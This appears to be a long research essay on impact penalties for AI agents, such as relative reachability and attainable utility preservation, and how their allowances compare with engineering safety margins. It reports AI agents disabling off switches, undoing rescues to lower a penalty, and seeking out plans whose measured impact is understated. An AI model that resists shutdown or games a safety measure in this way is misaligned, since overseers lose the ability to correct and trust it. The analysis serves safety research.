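Here ρ(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, and |S| is the number of states. The impact is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Another version of ρ takes values between 0 and 1 and falls as x takes longer to reach.

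Suppose a room holds two vases, and ignore the robot's position. There are four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. Breaking one vase cuts off two of the four, for an impact of 0.5, and breaking both cuts off three, for 0.75. An older measure, which depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

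Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the goal the designer really wants. For each auxiliary goal i, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. The agent's reward r becomes

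$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, as 1/R does in the other notation. This method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 8 and 5 if it did nothing for a moment. Dashing through the vase would change these scores to 0, 8 and 6. The changes total 11 and the original scores total 23, so the penalty is 11/23, or about 0.48, times λ. The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and the designer's true goal is probably one of them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) makes this idea more exact by modeling it as a game in which the agent learns its true goal only after it has started to act. According to the paper, good policies in this game score well on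 the imperfect goal while keeping the ability to pursue many others.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would let an agent disable its off switch, because doing so preserves its ability to pursue almost every goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) drops this feature and penalises only harmful changes.

A more serious weakness, which *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, is that AUP protects only the agent's own options. A robot that parks in front of a neighbour's door may lose none of its own.

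### Compared with what?

Every measure of change needs a baseline, and the obvious choices lead to strange behaviour. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state also tries to stop other people from changing things. In a toy restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

The designer could instead measure impact against a world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world where nobody successfully switched the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. This baseline solves the sushi problem, but it can lead a robot to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns points for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase is broken in the comparison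 world, so after collecting its points, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to match that world.

AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, but this can miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent has two time steps in which to disable its off switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the two choices look almost equally good for the auxiliary goals. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is therefore 1, whereas comparing it with being shut down would give 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of doing nothing after each choice.

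Doing nothing may be a bad reference point. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. An agent penalized only for outcomes worse than a crash has a lot of freedom. They also show that comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can discourage an agent from tidying up. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so.

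### How large an allowance?

A designer can use an impact measure in two ways. A constrained agent chooses the plan with the highest utility among those with impact no greater than R. A scaled agent subtracts impact divided by R from each plan's utility and chooses the plan with the highest result, as the robot with the vase did. Its route round the table had a utility of 6 and an impact of 2, while the route straight across had a utility of 8 and an impact of 10.

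| Version | Going round is best from | Dashing across is best from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | R = 2 | R = 10 | 5 |
| Scaled | R = 1/3 | R = 4 | 12 |

The scaled version leaves more room because of diminishing returns. The dash has 10 units of impact and earns 8 points, so it beats staying put once R passes 1.25. But compared with going round the table, the dash earns only 2 more points and has 8 more units of impact. A more ambitious plan beats a modest one when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility, which here is 8 / 2, or 4.

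When R is close to zero, a scaled agent chooses the least disruptive plan, which is normally to do nothing. As R rises, it moves to plans with higher utility and higher impact. Once R is large enough, it chooses the plan with the highest utility whatever the impact, so it is an ordinary maximiser of the flawed objective.

That is why Turner recommends starting with a small R and raising it slowly. If R is too small, the agent is useless, but the designer can try again. After a catastrophe, the designer may not be able to. How slowly to raise R depends on the gap.

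#### The buffer

Let R₁ be a value by which some acceptable plan is sure to have become the best one, and R₂ a value below which no catastrophic plan can be the best. The agent's plans are *α-buffered* if

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} \ge 1 + \alpha$$

With a buffer of 1, R₂ is at least twice R₁, so a designer who starts below R₁ and doubles R until the agent does something acceptable can't skip the safe range. For the robot, R₁ is 1/3 and R₂ is 4, so the buffer α is 11.

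The robot has three plans, but nobody can list all the plans open to a capable agent. Turner's main result needs only four numbers. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the plans are α-buffered whenever

$$\frac{\text{smallest catastrophic impact}}{\text{largest reasonable impact}} \ge \frac{1+\alpha}{\text{utility range of reasonable plans}}$$

The utility range is the difference in utility between the best reasonable plan and the worst one the designer would accept. Let C be the smallest catastrophic impact and M the largest reasonable one. A catastrophic plan scores at most 1 − C/R, which is negative while R is below C, so doing nothing beats it. The best reasonable plan scores at least its utility minus M/R. Once R exceeds M/(utility range), that score is higher than the utility of the worst reasonable plan, so the agent no longer chooses anything worse than that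 plan. Dividing C by M/(utility range) gives the criterion.

Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 unit and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The agent will have stopped choosing inadequate plans by R = 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and it can't choose a catastrophe before R = 10. The ratio is 3, so α is 2. The bound is tighter if we compare a catastrophe with the worst reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. The agent then can't choose a catastrophe before R = (10 − 1) / (1 − 0.4), or 15, so the ratio is 4.5 and α is 3.5.

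The designer's standards matter as much as the impact ratio. A designer who would accept only plans with utility between 0.65 and 0.7 has a utility range of 0.05 and can't be sure of getting an acceptable plan until R = 20. That is past the point where a catastrophic plan might be chosen, so the criterion guarantees no buffer.

In engineering terms, 1 + α acts as a safety factor and α as a margin, so a buffer of 2 corresponds to a safety factor of 3. With R at 3.3, the designer could have set R up to three times too high without making a catastrophe the best plan. Alternatively, the measure could understate the impact of every catastrophe by a factor of up to three.

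#### What the result assumes

The result holds only if every catastrophic plan available to the agent has at least the stated minimum impact. In the example, a catastrophic plan that the measure wrongly rated at 2 units could be the best plan at R = 3.3, and an agent that searches through many plans may well find it. The ratio of 10 is also an informal estimate, though it does estimate the right quantity.

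The designer also needs a unit of impact. A buffer is a ratio, so the designer can't tell from it whether R = 1 allows a tiny impact or an enormous one, and a team that has proved a buffer of 1 could still start with R far too high. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of AUP, suggests building a device that makes a single paperclip and using the impact of that as the unit. In case the device has an unusually large effect, the designer could instead use the smallest non-zero impact of 50 similar actions. If utility can't exceed 1, an agent with R set to one unit will never choose a plan with more than one paperclip's worth of impact, because doing nothing would score higher.

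Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who weakens the penalty in fixed steps can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The robot behaves well when λ, or 1/R, is between 0.25 and 3. A designer who starts at 10 and subtracts 5 each time tries 10, 5 and 0, and the vase breaks at the third attempt. Halving λ instead gives 10, 5 and 2.5, and the robot behaves well at 2.5. But halving is safe only for a designer who already knows that the buffer is at least 1. Lindner and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's observation that the useful range can be very small.

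Relative reachability, at least in its simplest form, seems unlikely to provide a large buffer. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them makes a share 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. If the task itself requires one such irreversible change, the worst catastrophe has only about twice the impact of a reasonable plan, so α in Turner's criterion must be less than 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which would help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

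### Early experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties on gridworlds, grids of squares in which an agent moves one step at a time. Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baseline and measure in three of them, averaging over 20 runs each. Relative reachability and AUP, both with the step-by-step baseline, avoided the bad behaviour in all three. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on the designer's true objective, which the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare measures, but a designer whose objective is misspecified doesn't have that score. The results therefore don't show whether anyone could have found the right strength in advance.

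Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In each, the agent could earn 1 point for its task. If it also caused a particular side effect, they subtracted 2 points from its performance score, a penalty the agent did not observe. AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
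| Bumping into a pacing human | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Much of AUP's advantage came from its step-by-step baseline and from penalising gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two choices. It was more surprising that random goals worked, and that as few as five were enough.

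The default penalty strength, λ = 0.67, was within a factor of 1.5 of the limit above which the agent became useless. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals afterwards, and the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, was a harder test. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so an agent can destroy a pattern just by walking past it, and the game has billions of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave an agent a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small neural network trained on random play, and compared this agent with one that had no penalty.

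| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, simple levels | 28% | Higher |
| Adding cells, more patterns to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Adding cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The gains vary a good deal between tasks. A cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the removal task and in the levels with more patterns. But where cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The agents were also mostly playing levels they had trained on. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

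### Language-model agents

Most agents people now use are language models with access to tools, and they need some restraint of this kind. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tasks chosen to reveal unintended harm, frontier agents averaged over 95.1 per cent for completing the tasks but only 37.0 per cent for completing them safely.

Most recent penalties for such agents target harms that somebody has already identified. *RLVP* (2026) trains models by rewarding the outcome and penalising rule-breaking along the way, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model there rarely solved the task with or without it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies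 agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in cases designed as traps. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

These penalties resemble an engineer's check for a known failure mechanism more than a general reserve. *Small agents should know what their tools do* limits irreversible actions directly, using a guard called POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to undo. This is close to relative reachability with a fixed limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extension of AUP but ranks low impact above the task, so the agent can't accept more impact to do the task better. This removes the need to choose R, but in effect it sets R very low.

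Overman and Bayati stay closest to the original idea. In place of auxiliary goals they use a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and each one scores every action the agent is considering. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. The strength of the penalty then adjusts itself after every step:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\text{loss} - \text{target})$$

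The loss is 1 after a violation and 0 after a clean step, though it can also fall in between. η is the step size, and the target is the violation rate the designer will tolerate. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation.

They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which human annotations mark unethical choices. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 model played, and five smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

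| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cost nothing in reward, but the strictest one gave up more than a quarter of it.

Overman and Bayati also prove a bound that matches Turner's. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action beats the default by more than B in utility, then any λ of at least B/κ is safe. In Turner's notation, R can go up to κ/B, which equals the smallest catastrophic impact when utility runs from 0 to 1. Their method doesn't require knowing κ in advance, because the agent's failures show when λ is too low. But because it has to learn from failures, they acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For those, a designer still needs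 to know in advance that the gap is there.

### Can the measure do without values?

Lindner and colleagues doubt that an impact measure removes the need to tell an AI what people value, though this apparent advantage is part of its appeal. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a little toxic gas and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, the toxic one gets the smaller penalty. Changing the penalty's strength doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weaker one still risks the release of toxic waste.

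Unpredictable environments make impact harder to measure. Almost any action can change next month's weather, so a measure that counts every difference penalizes every action heavily, and an agent that predicts better sees more differences. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing only the probabilities of a large number of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, with and without the AI. An AI that makes breakfast for a voter might unknowingly swing an election, but this would count as low impact because nobody could have predicted it. Lindner and colleagues reply that coarse facts can be chaotic too, and that a measure must also distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

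Some critics argue that no measure can be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Any two of these are fairly easy to combine. For example, a measure that assigns an impact of 1.01 to everything except doing nothing is value-free. With utility capped at 1 and R set to 1, it is also perfectly safe, but the agent never does anything. Nobody has proved that a measure can't meet all three conditions. One contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* complains that penalizing side effects also discourages good ones, and that it is hard to tell which consequences are side effects and which are part of the task.

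I think the critics are probably right about a capable agent with a wide choice of actions, but a measure can depend on values and still be useful, as long as it is easier to specify than everything people care about. For example, a list of toxic substances could help a chemical plant's designers a great deal. Lindner and colleagues suggest another way to bring values in, by having the agent ask its designer before acting when the penalty is high.

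## Which features of engineering margins carry over to an AI?

Engineers give up some performance in case their model is wrong, and this practice carries over almost unchanged to AI agents. They also have ways to check whether a margin is large enough, such as breaking a test article or studying past accidents, but most of these carry over only in part. This comparison assumes that the agent does not search for plans whose impact the impact measure underestimates.

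### Giving up performance

Early engineers called the safety factor the measure of their ignorance. Lindner and colleagues quote a similar interpretation of the penalty strength λ, as roughly how wrong the designer believes the objective may be. A designer certain of the objective would set λ to zero, just as an engineer certain of every load and material could build to a safety factor of 1.

Varshney and Alemzadeh similarly recommend models that people can interpret, even where this lowers accuracy on standard tests, because people can then spot and remove patterns that might cause harm on new data. They also describe a kind of safety factor for fairness, which caps a protected group's expected harm at 5/4 of everyone else's.

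AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes setting them at about the point where risk becomes "substantial", to leave a margin before it becomes "severe". As in engineering, the margin allows for uncertainty in estimates of risk and for the possibility that testers may not discover everything a model can do.

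### A common unit

A beam's safety factor is the same whether loads are measured in tonnes or pounds. Turner's buffer is also a ratio, but its size depends on which impact measure the designer uses, because different measures are not just different units for the same quantity. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, the task requires breaking one, and the catastrophe is breaking them all. Under relative reachability, the catastrophe has only about twice the impact of the task. If impact is the number of broken vases, the catastrophe has 100 times the impact.

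Ditlevsen and Madsen found a similar weakness in the single safety factor, and engineering codes deal with it by prescribing the formula. AI designers could agree on a standard impact measure too. But an engineer can check the formula by loading a beam until it breaks, and there is no such test of whether an impact measure tracks harm.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the allowance R also has to convert impact into reward. The robot that fetches a box goes round the table when R is 1. If its designer multiplies every reward by ten but leaves R at 1, the route round the table scores 58 and the route that breaks the vase scores 70, so the robot breaks the vase.

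Thresholds for AI models lack a common unit as well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature industries judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, while many AI organisations estimate marginal risk, the difference from a baseline that each chooses for itself.

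*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures margins in a unit closer to an engineer's. An agent's margin is the number of random actions it could take before the expected loss of reward passes a set limit. This is estimated from a simpler quantity, such as the gap between the rewards the agent expects from its best and worst actions. In an Atari game, 47 per cent of losses came within the smallest 5 per cent of margins, so a supervisor could concentrate on those moments. However, because the margin is defined by the agent's own reward, it covers random mistakes by an agent with the right objective but not the competent pursuit of a wrong one.

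### One score for every kind of harm

Turner's criterion depends on the catastrophe with the least measured impact, much as a beam's strength depends on its weakest part. Suppose an impact measure assigns at most 1 to reasonable plans at a factory, 30 to deleting the company's records, and 3 to releasing toxic gas. The score for gas then limits the agent's impact allowance on every task. An engineer can replace a beam's weak bolts with stronger ones and leave the rest alone. The designer can similarly give gas more weight in the measure, but only after noticing that the measure underrates it.

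Adding harms together can also make the penalty for losing one goal completely smaller than the penalty for a slight loss across all goals. Suppose an agent under attainable utility preservation (AUP) has 30 auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each. An action that reduces one score to zero changes the total by 10 out of 300, for a penalty of 0.033 times λ. An action that lowers every score by 5 per cent changes it by 15, for a penalty of 0.05 times λ. Engineers avoid this problem by never averaging their safety factors. A beam with factors of 2, 1.4 and 0.9 fails because one factor is below 1, even though the average is 1.43.

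A designer could penalise the largest proportional change instead of the sum. Ruining one goal would then count 20 times as much as the slight change to all of them. But most useful actions ruin some goal, even if it is only the goal of leaving things as they were, so this agent might never act.

The single score has one advantage over separate factors, which is that it may catch a harm nobody has listed. An engineer's factor against a named mechanism does that only by luck. Anterola and colleagues prefer separate limits for AI models. They base their thresholds for misuse in cyberattacks and biology on expected harm, and their threshold for AI that automates AI research on the observed rate of AI progress. Like a list of failure mechanisms, these separate limits don't cover dangers that nobody has listed.

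### Is less impact safer?

The toxicologists' rule of dividing a harmless animal dose by 10 is the simplest case of a longer formula, which Clausen and Cantwell give in full:

$$\text{reference dose} = \frac{\text{harmless animal dose}}{U_A \times U_H \times U_S \times U_D \times M}$$

$U_A$ allows for differences between animals and people, and $U_H$ for people who are unusually sensitive, such as pregnant women. Both are often 10. $U_S$ covers studies that were too short, $U_D$ covers missing data, and experts set M by judgement. If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did rats no harm in a long and complete study, the reference dose is 50 / (10 × 10), or 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

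The rule works only if a smaller dose never does more harm than a larger one, which Clausen and Cantwell call the monotonicity assumption. Toxicologists dispute it, because some substances may cause more of a particular harm at a low dose than at a higher one. Nutrients are a simpler exception. Vitamin A is poisonous in large doses, but too little can cause blindness, so dividing a harmless dose by 100 could make it dangerous.

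Structural engineers can usually assume that a lighter load is safer, but they check for exceptions. A strong wind can lift a light roof, so when American engineers check for uplift, they count only 90 per cent of the roof's weight.

An impact penalty relies on the same assumption, with doing nothing as the zero dose. Amodei and colleagues support it by arguing that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This argument is convincing for a tidy room, but less so where things are already going wrong.

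#### When doing nothing is the danger

Suppose a hospital robot is watching a patient who has stopped breathing, and its options have the same numbers as the box robot's. Calling a nurse corresponds to going round the table, and operating on the patient to dashing across. The robot calls the nurse for any R between one third and 4. Below one third, it lets the patient die, whereas the box robot was only useless.

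Turner's advice to start with a small R and raise it slowly would therefore begin with the fatal setting. Values of R both below and above the safe range are dangerous, so a designer who moves away from one limit gets closer to the other.

A different baseline doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues consider an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Even if the designer compares each outcome with a world in which the AI never acted, nobody is steering the car in that world. The researchers suggest that experts could write a default policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. Engineers face the same problem with an aircraft in flight, which can't stop when something goes wrong as a train usually can.

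#### When the penalty rewards harm

Suppose the hospital robot calls the nurse, the patient lives, and the robot collects its 6 points. If the designer measures impact against a world in which the robot never acted and the patient died, the patient's survival counts as impact. The robot can then reduce its penalty by undoing the rescue, like the robot that puts a vase back on the conveyor belt. Halving R doubles the gain from doing this. A stricter setting makes this harm more likely, so the toxicologist's rule would lead the designer to change R in the wrong direction.

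Lindner and colleagues explain why designers make this mistake. Designers typically reward an agent for completing a task but not for the consequences, even though the consequences are often why anyone wanted the task done. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but this gives the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Measuring an AI's impact from the starting state can reward interference. In a toy restaurant used by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the customer's sushi alone when there was no penalty, but interfered with it when penalized for changes from the starting state.

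A penalty on all change also discourages good side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, but would be penalized for using it.

"Less is safer" is therefore a poor rule for a driver or a nurse, but a reasonable one for an agent that fetches boxes or edits documents, provided that stopping is harmless and the baseline doesn't reward undoing or blocking changes.

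### Tests and accident records

Engineers can test a wing by loading it until it snaps, but nobody can test an AI by raising R in the real world until it causes a catastrophe. In a simulator, a designer can run this test thousands of times at little cost. Copies of a program are also identical, unlike beams. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, using historical data and deliberately extreme inputs.

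*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) describes tests that give engineers more than a pass or fail result. The tests produce large amounts of data to compare with the engineers' models, and a mismatch reveals something the models left out. Byrnes is a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before turning to the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). His colleagues there built a component for the Parker Solar Probe. They could not test it in the Sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, but they understood it well enough to extrapolate, and it worked there the first time.

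Turner's criterion gives designers something similar to check. In the earlier example, the assumed impacts imply that the agent will not choose a catastrophe while R is below 15. If it causes one in simulation when R is 8, at least one of the assumptions is false. If it causes none, the designer has learned only about the plans available in the simulator.

#### Random and systematic failures

Engineers can calculate with failure rates because parts often fail at random. A factory with 1,000 pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, should expect about one failure and can keep a spare. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur until somebody changes it. A thousand robots whose objective omits vases will all break a vase in the same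 situation, and a spare robot with the same objective doesn't help.

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks measures reliability in "nines". A system that makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time has three nines, and each further nine means a tenth as many mistakes. Hendrycks warns that nines measure how often a system fails but not how badly. The number of nines is also a poor guide to a systematic fault, because the failure rate in testing depends on how often testers happened to create the situation that triggers the fault.

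One commenter on Byrnes's post is more hopeful about redundancy, arguing that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre are sound, the task resembles building a reliable institution from unreliable people. Redundancy works to the extent that the AIs fail independently, and copies of one model may not.

#### Codes and enforcement

Engineers revise their codes after accidents, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think AI developers should learn from accidents too. They reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety science to apply. In disasters such as Challenger, people knew of the hazards beforehand, but organisations failed to act.

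One AI case is a misspecified objective. Developers of a model that allocated healthcare used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. An impact penalty would not obviously have helped, because the objective itself misrepresented the task. But once reviewers find such an error, developers can correct every copy of the model at once, which engineers can't do with bridges.

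Accident reviews help with harms that people survive and can trace, and they depend on the system staying the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on models owned by other companies, which may change them in ways the application's owner can't control. A margin that a team tuned for one version may not suit the next.

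Outside enforcement depends on institutions, so it could apply to AI too. At present, a developer who uses an impact penalty chooses the allowance and has a commercial reason to raise it, much as reactor owners had a reason to use up their 2 per cent power margin. Anterola and colleagues warn that a lack of common minimum thresholds could start a race to the bottom. Enforcement can also fail. Kroll and colleagues describe how, before the fatal 737 MAX accidents, Boeing was under business pressure and argued to regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence for its use on the MAX, where it worked differently.

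### Does the engineer's approach need a specification?

A bridge designer knows what the bridge must do and under what traffic and winds. Specifications can still be wrong, as in Hendrycks's example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut off the thrusters when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors were triggered when the legs unfolded, so the software shut off the thrusters too early and the craft crashed, though no part had failed. NASA's engineers could have written the correct rule, but AI researchers disagree about whether anyone could do so for a general AI.

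Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each application.

Joshua Achiam's later statements, collected in Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, bear directly on impact penalties. In 2023 he argued that there is market demand for handing decisions to AI, so a strategy that relies on AI never gaining power or resources is "dead on arrival". He would rather have designers study the decisions an AI will make and set limits for each field, such as how much it may spend on its own computing. These limits resemble an engineer's separate safety factors more than a single allowance.

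Byrnes replies that the most valuable AGI would do things nobody had thought of. He imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, while one that reliably obeys its spirit would need only a single instruction not to do bad things.

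Byrnes still thinks something like the engineers' practices is essential. The first time AGIs can act freely across the world, they will have to make acceptable decisions without a second attempt, and engineers know no other way to make a new system work the first time in a new setting. He expects the specification to describe the AI's motivation instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write it.

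Some commenters defend more modest goals. One would aim for 99.99 per cent reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes answers that this is like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another commenter would limit physical quantities that engineers understand well and can measure in shared units, such as the computing power and electricity an AI uses, or build a switch that cuts power to its data centre.

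The disagreement is mainly about how much conditions in use will differ from those in testing. For an agent with a fixed set of tools and a familiar job, the difference may be small, in which case the modest work is good engineering. Mowshowitz considers ordinary safety practices necessary but not sufficient, though he thinks they might at least reveal problems serious enough to make developers stop.

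#### Narrowing the job

When an AI system lacks a specification, engineers who apply safety methods to it often restrict where it operates. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), conventional engineering standards don't apply directly to machine learning, so industrial safety standards recommend limiting the operating domain of critical functions. Khlaaf wants developers to define such an operating envelope for general AI models too. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

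Khlaaf also separates safety from meeting the designer's intent. A self-driving car might be required to choose the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid crossing a lane boundary if this forced another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An impact penalty similarly adds an independent limit on harm to an objective, but the limit is much vaguer.

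Hendrycks lists eight principles of safe design for AI, and safety factors are not among them. The closest to an impact penalty is the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the access it needs for its task. A robot that can't enter a room won't break the vases in it, whatever its objective and even if its impact is measured badly. But someone must decide in advance what access the task requires.

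Much of the appeal of an impact penalty is that its designer doesn't need to describe good behaviour in full, but the designer must still know that every catastrophe has a large measured impact. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a partial way to check this, based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the system states in which those outcomes could occur. A designer could make such a list, calculate the impact of each outcome, and compare the smallest with the impact of a reasonable plan. This would give an upper limit on the true buffer, since an unlisted catastrophe might have a smaller impact. The estimate would be most trustworthy in a narrow job, where the designer could also guard against most of the listed harms directly.

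| Feature | In engineering | For an impact penalty | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance covers model error | Heavier beams and aircraft | Slower or less useful agent | Yes |
| Shared unit | Load and strength are both forces | Ratio depends on the impact measure | Only with an agreed measure |
| One factor per failure mechanism | The smallest factor governs | One score for all harms | No, but it may cover unlisted harms |
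| Less is safer | Usually true of loads | True if inaction is safe and the baseline is sound | Sometimes |
| Tests to destruction | Engineers break real articles | Designers can do this only in simulation | Partly |
| Failure statistics | Parts often fail at random, at known rates | Copies share the same flaw | Mostly not |
| Codes revised after accidents | Long record of similar structures | Possible for harms people survive and trace | Partly |
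| Outside enforcement | Codes and regulators | Developer chooses the allowance | Not yet |
| Known specification | Known job and conditions | Penalty stands in for what is missing | Only in narrow jobs |

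## What happens when the agent optimises against the penalty?

If an engineer misjudges one joint in a bridge, wind and traffic will overload it only by chance. An agent with an impact penalty, however, compares plans and carries out the one with the highest score. When the measure understates a plan's impact, the plan's score is too high, so the agent tends to choose plans whose impact is understated.

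Engineers have seen optimisation remove a margin, as with columns that buckle two ways at once and Doyle's controllers, but they could test those designs before anyone relied on them. An agent that searches for plans and then carries them out may leave no time for such tests.

### How a search finds the errors

Any impact measure is an approximation, so it overstates the impact of some plans and understates that of others. This moves plans with an understated impact up the agent's ranking and the others down. Since the agent takes the top plan, that plan's true impact tends to be larger than its measured impact, and the error tends to grow with the number of plans compared. Similarly, when companies bid for an oil field and can only estimate its worth, the winner is often the one that guessed too high.

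Suppose, as an illustration, that one plan in a million is catastrophic but has a measured impact near zero and scores better than any safe plan. Testers who tried 10,000 random plans would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But an agent that compares a million plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one catastrophic plan, which it would then choose because of its higher score. If the agent compares ten million plans, its chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000.

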